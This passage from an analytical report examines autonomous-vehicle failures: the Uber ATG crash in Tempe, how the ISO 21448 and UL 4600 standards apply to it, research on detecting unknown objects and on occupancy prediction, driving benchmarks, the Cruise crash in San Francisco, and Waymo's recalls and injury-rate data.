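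The standard's vocabulary fits the crash closely. An "insufficiency of specification" is an incomplete or unsuitable specification, and a "performance insufficiency" is a technical limit. Either contributes to dangerous behaviour when a "triggering condition" activates it. In Tempe, the missing crossing goal was an insufficiency of specification, the unstable labels were a performance insufficiency, and a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night was the triggering condition. ISO's example of a gap in a specification is an uncommon road sign that the system cannot process because nobody included it.

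A developer who follows the standard looks for such insufficiencies, including those in the planning algorithms, and for conditions that might trigger them. The developer then changes the design or restricts its use where the risk is too high, and evaluates both known and unknown scenarios. Nobody can list the unknown scenarios, so the developer estimates the risk that remains from them and compares it with a criterion such as a maximum accident rate per kilometre.

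An estimate of that kind could have missed the fault. ATG's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before its software failed in the fatal crash. That is more than half a million miles if every trip was a full lap. Mileage can be used to estimate how often a system causes harm, but not to identify which of its assumptions is wrong.

ATG, however, already knew about midblock crossings, so the analysis of known hazards should have covered them. Peter Ladkin, a safety specialist in Bielefeld to whom Driscoll was replying, thought that any decent hazard identification would have caught both the unsuitable object categories and the loss of motion data whenever an object was reclassified. Ladkin was relying on a press account that suggested the software had no category for pedestrians away from crossings. That was probably an overstatement, but his point about the lost motion data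 does not depend on it.

The standard also addresses the operator's role, with an example of a driver-assistance system that causes harm only when its sensing is faulty and its camera fails to detect that the driver is inattentive. ATG's camera recorded the operator but did not warn anyone that she was looking down.

ISO 21448 would probably have led a careful developer to identify the crossing scenario, but it would not have forced ATG to do so. ISO describes it as "a general argument framework and guidance on measures", and it applies to systems in series-production vehicles, not to a developmental system in a test car. The analysis also covers false alarms. An annex to ISO's 2021 draft of the standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, gives a worked example of setting an acceptable rate of false activations for automatic emergency braking.

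### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a developer to write a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The third edition, from March 2023, is current. The standard's committee met in April 2026 to discuss proposed revisions, including an annex with an example safety case, according to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's notice *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

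Each requirement in UL 4600 comes with "prompt elements", a list of points for the developer to consider. These address the problem of unlisted road users more directly than a formal proof does, because they include cases that other engineers have already thought of. Nat Beuse, who became head of safety at ATG after the crash, was among the first members of the standard's technical panel. He said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* that nobody could design a vehicle to UL 4600, but that it forces a developer to put together the pieces of a safety argument.

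The argument must also pass an independent assessment. Koopman, a principal contributor to the standard, explains in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* that the assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, and may work for the developer. Such an assessor could have asked ATG for evidence that its software still tracked a person's movement after it changed the person's label. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022) records that the 2022 edition revised the requirements for object tracking, so by then, at least, the subject was among those to be assessed.

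UL's standard *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) covers only vehicles that operate without human supervision. It would not have covered ATG's test drives, which relied on an operator, but it would have applied to the driverless taxis that ATG hoped to launch.

If UL 4600 had applied, it would have made the crossing harder to overlook than ISO 21448 would, because ATG would have had to argue explicitly that its cars avoid pedestrians. But a safety case can contain the same assumption as the software. UL Standards & Engagement reports Koopman's example of an argument about pedestrians, in which the vehicle must "maneuver around detected pedestrians" and stop if it cannot. ATG's software could have met that goal on paper and still hit Herzberg, because it detected her but never classified her as a pedestrian. To expose the assumption, the assessor would have had to ask what the car does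 about people it classifies as something else.

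## Whether later driving systems fail in the same way

If a car could plan safely without classifying people, an assessor would have less reason to ask how it handles those it misclassifies. ATG's researchers worked on software of this kind after the crash. Other groups have since tested driving models on unfamiliar objects and on pedestrians who step into the road. These experiments can isolate the cause of a failure, but mostly in research models. Driverless taxis have also built up a record in real traffic on public streets, though it seldom includes what the software predicted.

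### Finding objects without naming them

*Identifying Unknown Instances for Autonomous Driving* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2019) opens with a driver who changes lanes to avoid a small black animal and learns only afterwards that it was a raccoon. The researchers, who worked at ATG and the University of Toronto, wanted software that could likewise use lidar data to detect objects it could not identify.

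A lidar produces a cloud of points, with nothing to mark where one object ends and the next begins. Their neural network gives each point a list of numbers, called an embedding, and training makes these numbers similar for points on the same object. The network also calculates a typical embedding for each object of a known class that it detects, and assigns nearby points to that object. The leftover points are "unknown". A clustering algorithm then groups them using the distance

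d² = β × (distance in space)² + (1 − β) × (difference in embedding)²,

where β sets the balance between the two terms. Points that are close together and have similar embeddings become one object without a class.

The known classes were vehicle, pedestrian, motorbike and road. Wong and colleagues tested the method on recorded drives in which they had marked more than 10,000 other objects by hand, and on a second collection of 289 rare ones, including forklifts, tractors and horses. The method found 71 percent of the unknown objects in the first set and 67 percent in the second, compared with 69 and 63 percent for the best alternative. Because the hand labels did not cover everything in a scene, the researchers did not measure how often the method reported an object that wasn't there. Such false alarms had led ATG to hold back braking.

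The method would have done little to help Herzberg, because ATG's lidar had already detected her and the software had a class for objects it could not identify. The software had no way to predict that such an object would move, and Wong and colleagues left the use of motion to future work.

The closed-set assumption has also persisted. According to *Open-Set LiDAR Panoptic Segmentation Guided by Uncertainty-Aware Learning* (2025), most existing models that divide a lidar scene into objects still cannot detect unknown ones. The paper's method trains a network to assign high uncertainty to unfamiliar parts of the scene, then looks for objects there.

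### Predicting which space will be occupied

Another ATG group dealt with motion more directly in *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (Sadat, Casas and colleagues, 2020). Driving software usually detects objects, discards those below a confidence threshold, tracks the rest and predicts a path for each. The group's network skips most of these steps. It divides the ground into squares 0.4 metres wide and estimates the probability that something will occupy each square, at half-second intervals up to five seconds ahead.

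The network makes this forecast from a map and the last ten lidar sweeps. A moving object of any kind shows up as a difference between the sweeps. The software keeps no separate record for each object, so a change of label has no record to erase. It also applies no threshold, so the planner still receives a low probability where the presence of an object is uncertain.

The planner compares many possible paths for the car. In simplified form, the safety cost of passing through a place at a given moment is

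cost = a × p + b × p × v,

where p is the probability that the place is occupied, v is the car's speed, and a and b are weights learned from human driving. Take some invented numbers, with a = 10 and b = 1. If the car holds 20 m/s and reaches a place that has a 30 percent chance of being occupied, the cost is 10 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 20 = 9. If it slows to 16 m/s and arrives after the chance has dropped to 5 percent, the cost is 10 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 16 = 1.3. The planner slows down unless the discomfort and lost progress cost more than 7.7. A crossing that is far from certain can therefore still affect the car's speed. This differs from set-based prediction, which allows for every reachable place and can support a guarantee.

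This design still uses classes. The network makes separate forecasts for vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians because the planner learns different weights for them. It makes no separate forecast for horses. The three forecasts can overlap, as when a person gets out of a car, so a woman pushing a bicycle could count as both a pedestrian and a bicycle.

The map could also bring back ATG's old assumption. Sadat and colleagues include the map partly because bicycles normally follow lanes and pedestrians usually keep to sidewalks and crosswalks. A network trained on ordinary traffic will learn this tendency and should then give a midblock crossing a low probability, which is still better than leaving out the possibility altogether.

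On 1,500 recorded scenes, the occupancy system's planned path hit another road user within five seconds in 1.8 percent of cases, compared with 2.9 percent for an earlier ATG planner. In 80 simulated scenes, one or two hidden vehicles broke the rules and drove into the car's route. The occupancy system collided in 9.8 percent of runs, compared with 18.5 percent for a version that predicted separate paths for detected objects. The occupancy system also drove about 5 percent slower on average, so part of the gain may come from general caution. All the rule-breakers were vehicles, so the simulations did not test a pedestrian crossing midblock.

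### Driving models on unfamiliar roads

Many newer research systems are end-to-end models, neural networks that learn to turn sensor data into a driving plan by imitating examples. Any assumption that unknown objects stay still comes from the training data rather than from a rule someone wrote, which makes it harder to find.

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven driving models for these assumptions in the simulator CARLA. It used 100 pairs of short routes. The two routes in each pair have the same road and traffic, but one includes a situation that is not in CARLA's standard scenarios, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. Any difference in the result should come from that change. The models' success rate fell by an average of 22.8 percent on the changed routes.

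For the four best models, a score combining success with driving quality dropped by 7 percent when they had to slow or stop for something that looked unfamiliar, by 34 percent when they had to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle, and by 54 percent when the situation required behaviour that was rare in training.

One of these rare situations was a small group of people walking along the car's lane. SimLingo, a model that generates descriptions of its own driving, collided on 87 percent of these routes, and its descriptions often had it following a car or cyclist that did not exist. ATG's software likewise labelled a pedestrian first as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. In both cases, the available descriptions were weighted towards things that normally travel along lanes.

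Better perception did not reliably solve the problem. In a scene where vehicles blocked the whole road, the model TransFuser++ correctly detected one of them and still planned to drive on at full speed. PlanT 2.0, which receives the exact position of every object from the simulator, did worse than any other model on blocked roads, where its performance fell by nearly 70 percent. A planner can therefore fail even when it has accurate positions for every object, which is relevant to the dispute over whether classification or prediction caused the Tempe crash.

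In *PlanT 2.0* (2025), Gerstenecker and colleagues report that their driving model steered around roadworks in its lane but stopped reacting once they removed the traffic cones. It had apparently learned to respond to cones instead of learning a general rule about blocked lanes. When they had the model drive through the scene, removing the cones and leaving only the large warning sign reduced its score from 100 to 0.

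Two of the models were also more likely to respond correctly to deer and zebras, which have long legs like a person's, than to pigs and crocodiles. A system of this kind can handle a new object if it resembles a familiar one, so it is difficult to predict from a list of classes which objects the system will fail to handle.

A rule-based planner with full access to the simulator succeeded on 95 percent of the altered routes, so most of them were solvable. Comparing it with the other systems is not fair, however, because Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended this planner to handle their scenarios. They limit their claims to the simulator, and a commercial system trained on far more varied driving may not share these particular behaviors.

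### Driving models and people who cross

Three benchmarks from 2026 resemble Herzberg's case more closely. *Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) tested two models in CARLA on ten routes labeled "pedestrian jaywalking", most of which involve someone running out in front of the car. LEAD, which uses cameras, lidar and radar, collided on seven routes, and SimLingo, which uses only cameras, collided on five. The difference between the models means little with so few routes.

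In one stormy night-time scene, LEAD had a running child in view for 1.2 seconds and alternated between braking and speeding up before hitting the child at 21 km/h. SimLingo had the child in view for 0.65 seconds and hit the child at 36 km/h. At that speed, a car covers about 6.5 metres in 0.65 seconds and needs about 5.5 metres to stop under braking of 9 m/s², so even a perfect response would barely have avoided the collision. LEAD's failure is harder to justify because the child was in view for almost twice as long.

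Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven end-to-end driving models on more realistic images in *Controllable and Photorealistic Pedestrian Risky Motion Generation for End-to-End Driving Safety Evaluation*. They extracted 422 scenes of real conflicts between vehicles and pedestrians from 10,352 traffic videos and trained a generator to produce similar movements. They then inserted the generated pedestrians into 88 reconstructed street scenes and gave the resulting camera views to the models. The average overall score fell from 88.8 to 47.4.

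That figure makes the models look worse than the other results do. The average score for avoiding collisions fell only from about 97 to 84. Much of the remaining drop comes from a rule that ends the route as soon as the planned path leads to a collision within half a second. The scenes also did not change in response to the models' plans, so a car that would have slowed down early still met the pedestrian at the recorded place. The models had trouble with the pedestrian but still followed the road well, and their score for staying on the drivable part of it hardly changed.

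*AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turns recorded drives into interactive scenes in which both the car and the pedestrian can react. After a reaction delay, the pedestrian decides when to cross based on the car's current distance and speed. If the car becomes a threat during the crossing, the pedestrian can hesitate, run or retreat.

Li and colleagues found that replaying recorded traffic, which does not react to the car, overstates collision rates but undercounts the collisions the car causes. The pedestrians that Liu and colleagues inserted could not react to the car's plan either, so the collision scores in that study may be similarly distorted.

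Collision rates in simulation depend on how the simulated pedestrians behave as well as on the car. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) reports that CARLA's standard pedestrian was in a collision in 23.3 percent of test runs, compared with 7.5 percent for a model designed to cross as people do. Even the lower rate is well above that of real traffic. A raw collision rate from a simulator is therefore a poor estimate of how often a car would hit someone, although it can still be used to compare two systems in the same test.

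These benchmarks measure whether the car hits the person. None of them deliberately makes an object's label change back and forth, which was central to the failure in Tempe, and an end-to-end model may not have an explicit label to change. The best recent evidence on unstable classification comes from a crash.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her about 20 feet. A human driver in a Nissan had hit her first and knocked her into the taxi's path. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from a two-part report that Cruise commissioned. The table gives the main steps.

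| Seconds from impact | Event | The Cruise software |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk against the signal | Soon predicts that she will cross its lane, and keeps accelerating |
| −4.8 | She is in the next lane, with the Nissan approaching | Predicts paths for her and the Nissan that could meet, but does not consider a collision between them |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | Holds its speed |
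| −2.0 | She is still close to the Nissan | Drops its track of her, then classifies and tracks her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | Speeds up slightly |
| −0.3 | She is directly ahead | Classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | She is about to be hit | Orders braking and steering because the space ahead is occupied |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph | Registers a side impact |
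| 1.8 | The taxi has stopped with her underneath | Starts pulling over |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest | Has stopped because of the abnormal wheel movement, without recognising her |

The software could represent the crossing. It had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute and correctly predicted that she would walk out of the car's lane, although she was breaking a traffic rule. In Tempe, Uber's software never correctly predicted the victim's path.

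The prediction failed because the software treated the pedestrian and the Nissan separately. Each had a plausible path, but the software did not account for what would happen if the paths met. This amounted to assuming that other road users do not hit each other. A driver who saw a car heading for someone in the next lane would probably slow down, even without knowing where the person would end up.

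A different assumption caused the dragging. The software had lost track of the pedestrian, and after the impact it acted as if nobody was under the car. This resembles Reiter's rule more closely than anything in the Tempe log, because the system treated a person as absent when it could not establish that she was there. The taxi's body blocked much of the lidar's view, but a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs after the collision but did not classify or track them.

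Both systems also discarded useful information about a person they had been tracking. ATG's software did this whenever it reclassified Herzberg, and Cruise's did it when its tracking became unreliable. A person who has just been hit a few feet away must still be nearby, so keeping the Cruise pedestrian's last known position as a possible hazard would have been enough reason for the car not to move.

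Cruise's software handled unidentified objects better than ATG's had. When classification failed, it braked for the occupied space, without ATG's one-second delay, because the object might be a person. It still acted too late. According to the technical part of Cruise's report, braking when the pedestrian entered the lane would have avoided hitting her. The software ordered braking about half a second later, after the taxi had covered roughly 14 of the 21.5 feet. Tracking occupied space helps most when the software forecasts which space will be occupied, but the taxi responded mainly to space that was already occupied.

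The management question also differed from the one in Tempe. ATG had trained its operators to expect people crossing midblock, whereas Cruise's staff described the need to track a pedestrian in such a collision as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that a developer's sense of what is reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering. A taxi company can be sure that other people will sometimes cause accidents around its cars, even if it cannot list all the ways this could happen.

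Waiting for remote staff after any collision is a simple precaution that would have covered many of these cases, and the software would not have needed a model of this particular collision. The Cruise taxi had been stopped for a twentieth of a second when it began to pull over. Remote staff connected to it within five seconds of the impact, but the dragging was already under way. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have preferred quick action because the public had criticized its stranded cars for blocking traffic. ATG had also limited hard braking, another cautious response, partly because it caused trouble when nothing was wrong.

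Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the following month. Its report left out safety engineering recommendations and is heavily redacted in places. Koopman advises readers to assume that it presents the company as favourably as possible. Even so, the timeline is damaging, and a large bias in Cruise's favour would mean that the software performed even worse than the report shows.

### The pickup that two Waymo cars hit

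Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had a much less serious failure ten weeks later. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle along the shared turn lane in the middle of the road. The pickup stuck out into the lane to the truck's right, where a Waymo car coming from behind hit it. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt.

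Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the notice it filed with NHTSA, attributes the collisions to an incorrect prediction of the pickup's motion. The software could make this error when a towed vehicle stayed at an angle instead of following in line behind the vehicle pulling it. The recall covered 444 vehicles, and Waymo had updated the software in all of them by 12 January 2024.

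The software apparently failed because it assumed that a vehicle on the road moves in one of the usual ways, but the notice does not specify which movement it predicted. It may have predicted that the pickup would swing into line behind the truck, or it may have treated the pickup as a separate vehicle that would travel in the direction its body pointed. At 30 mph, a vehicle traveling at 10 degrees to the road would shift sideways by about 15 feet in two seconds, more than the width of a lane. If the software predicted such a movement away from the Waymo car's path, it would have treated the lane as clear.

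Either version resembles the Tempe failure. ATG's software used the way bicycles usually move to predict that Herzberg would follow the lane, although she was walking across it. Waymo's software apparently relied on how vehicles usually move and gave too little weight to how this one was moving. The pickup stayed at its odd angle, so its observed motion would probably have been a better guide to its path than its type.

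The pickup was also an unusual arrangement of familiar things, like a woman walking beside a bicycle. A longer list of classes might have included "towed vehicle" and still missed this case. Waymo called the configuration exceptionally rare, which is plausible, but the second collision shows that even a rare configuration can cause repeated crashes. Every car in a fleet can run the same software, so several cars can fail to handle the same unusual object before anyone changes the software.

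Waymo discussed the collisions with NHTSA within four days and began updating its cars five days after that. This response was much better than Cruise's, and it suggests that a company can quickly correct a narrow error once the company has seen it.

### Recalls and investigations in 2025 and 2026

Later problems have been more persistent. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 after its cars had driven past stopped school buses with flashing lights and extended stop arms. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the repair had worked. Waymo had finished installing its new software on 17 November 2025, but most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after that date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo's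 recall notice reported no collisions.

School buses are almost certainly among the objects the software was designed to recognize, and every American driver learns to stop for them. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of a closed-world failure. The software may include the rule about stopping but apply it badly, for instance by misjudging whether it covers the car's lane. If the inquiry finds that the repair was inadequate, the incidents will seem to fit the rival account of Tempe better, in which a company knows about a hazard but does not control it well enough.

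The closed-world label better fits Waymo's failures at closed roads, where cars continued as if a normally open road were still open. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled almost 4,000 vehicles in June 2026 because the software could fail to recognise freeway construction zones and ramp closures. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that some cars had driven past ramp-closure signs.

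*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported two further recalls in November, covering all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. One was for entering closed freeway lanes, and the other was for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Another press report put the number of vehicles at 3,871.

California had barred Waymo's cars from its freeways a few days before these recalls. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* describes the state's reasons, which included three cars entering construction zones near Burlingame and a fourth trying to get past a highway patrol car that was deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo said the closed-lane problem had caused no collisions or injuries, and that the company was still developing a remedy.

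Hand signals from police are a standard example of what a closed-world model misses, and Waymo's engineers must have known that officers use them. As in Tempe, the likely problem was that the software failed, on a particular road, to handle something people at the company knew about. None of these recalls involves a failure to predict that a pedestrian would cross.

The number of recalled vehicles does not show how often a fault occurs. A software recall usually covers every car with the affected version, even if none of them has ever met the situation that triggers the fault. A company that reports minor faults promptly will also have more recalls than one that waits for a serious crash.

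### Injury rates and what recalls leave out

Unlike recalls, injury rates account for distance driven. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), by Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, compared Waymo's driving without a human at the wheel, up to January 2025, with human driving in the areas where Waymo operated. Waymo's cars had a 92 percent lower rate of crashes that injured a pedestrian.

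The study's result limits how badly Waymo's cars could be handling midblock crossings, though it does not settle how well they handle them. Suppose the cars were no better than human drivers at these crossings and never injured a pedestrian anywhere else. A 92 percent overall reduction in pedestrian injuries would then be possible only if 8 percent or less of the injuries caused by human drivers happened midblock. Over 70 percent of American pedestrian deaths happen between intersections, according to the figures that Landsberg cited after the Tempe crash. The share for injuries may be lower, but probably not as low as 8 percent. Waymo's cars therefore seem to handle ordinary midblock crossings considerably better than human drivers do.

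Waymo's own staff carried out the study, and its data end months before NHTSA's first school-bus investigation in October 2025. The study also covers only Waymo's cars, so it cannot show that Cruise's were as safe or that a new competitor's would be.

The injury rate and the recalls are compatible because a car can be very good at handling the situations that injure most pedestrians and still fail when a tow truck, a police officer or a road crew changes what normally happens. Each such case is rare, and many cause no injury, so they hardly affect the injury rate. For example, illegally passing a school bus doesn't raise the rate unless the car hits a child.

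It is harder to establish whether these failures have the same cause as the one in Tempe, because the public documents seldom describe the software. Waymo's notice about the pickup lists the cause of the defect as "NR", for "not reported". The redactions in Cruise's technical report cover even the direction in which the pedestrian was moving when the Nissan hit her. For the Tempe crash, by contrast, the NTSB published ATG's classes, its rules for assigning goals and a table of the predicted paths. Without similar details, an outsider can see that a later car failed to allow for something, but usually cannot tell whether the software had no way to represent it, gave it too little weight or recognised it too late.
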